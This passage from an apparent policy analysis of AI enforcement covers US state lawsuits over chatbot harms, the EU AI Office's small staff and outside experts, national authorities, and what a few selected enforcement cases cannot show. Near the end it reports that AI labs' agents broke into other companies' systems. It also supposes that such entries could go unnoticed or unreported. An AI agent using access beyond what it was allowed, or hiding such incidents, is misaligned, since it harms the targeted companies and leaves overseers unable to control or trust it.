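It will be harder to prove what caused a particular injury. A conversation log can show what the chatbot wrote to someone before a suicide, but not whether that person would have lived without it. The states also can't establish how common such conversations are from a few examples. They would need a representative sample of chats, which OpenAI holds and many of which are very private. More than a dozen private lawsuits raise similar issues. The states' cases were undecided in early December.

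If the states win, they could influence earlier stages of the AI lifecycle without a law on training, because a laboratory that has to pay for harm to users has a reason to test its models differently before release.

### Staff and national authorities

The AI Office has few people for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. According to Uuk, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit about two months later and found that budget and staffing limits had slowed enforcement. If the forecast of 165 models above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028 is right, a unit of that size would have about four models per person. Any single investigation of a company with a large legal team would also occupy a few of those people for months.

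The AI Office has outside help from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who will support model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Panel members can also alert the office to systemic risks. The office has opened separate channels for complaints about AI systems it supervises, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other firms' models. These companies may notice errors in a model's documentation long before officials do, but they may hesitate to report their own suppliers.

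Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. An open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the Parliament and several researchers called for full use of the Act's powers, including fines and removal from the market. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about their computing power and test results, Uuk reports. The second request seems more urgent, because officials who can't check a company's answer have little basis for a fine.

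Most deployers will deal with national authorities instead. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name them. A year after that deadline, the European Commission still warned that effective enforcement would depend on states naming their authorities properly and giving them enough resources. It did not say in its announcement how many had done so. A formal appointment would be weak evidence that a state can enforce the rules, since New York City's hiring law had a named authority from its first day and that authority lacked the expertise to enforce it.

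The gap matters most for systems like the CV tool, which the AI Office won't normally supervise. If the employer's country has no working authority when the hiring rules begin in December 2027, a rejected applicant would have nobody to inspect the employer's logs, even if those logs were complete.

### What a few chosen cases cannot show

These cases don't show how common breaches are, because agencies choose which cases to bring and tend to hear about breaches that are easy to notice. Rite Aid's customers knew that staff had stopped them, and a chatbot's users can save the conversation, but a parent whom the CV tool ranks too low has no similar evidence to show an investigator.

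The enforcement record also depends on what companies disclose. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after they had admitted the break-ins. A laboratory would appear to have a better record if its agents entered another company's systems without anyone noticing, or if it kept quiet about it. If investigations mostly follow companies' own reports, companies may become less willing to report, unless the penalty for hiding an incident is clearly worse than the penalty for having one.

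The outcomes of these cases don't show which stage is best to regulate. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the FTC's evidence. The return of Anthropic's models doesn't establish whether they had been dangerous in June or were safe by July. The companies also differed in size, money and willingness to contest enforcement, and the authorities used laws with very different standards of proof. A regulator may find it easier to act on how AI is used because duties work better at that stage, or because older laws happen to give it more powers there.

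The cases also can't measure deterrence, because a company that improves its tests after reading about another company's fine doesn't appear in any enforcement record. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to inspect a random sample of companies before and after an enforcement action, including companies that nobody had complained about.
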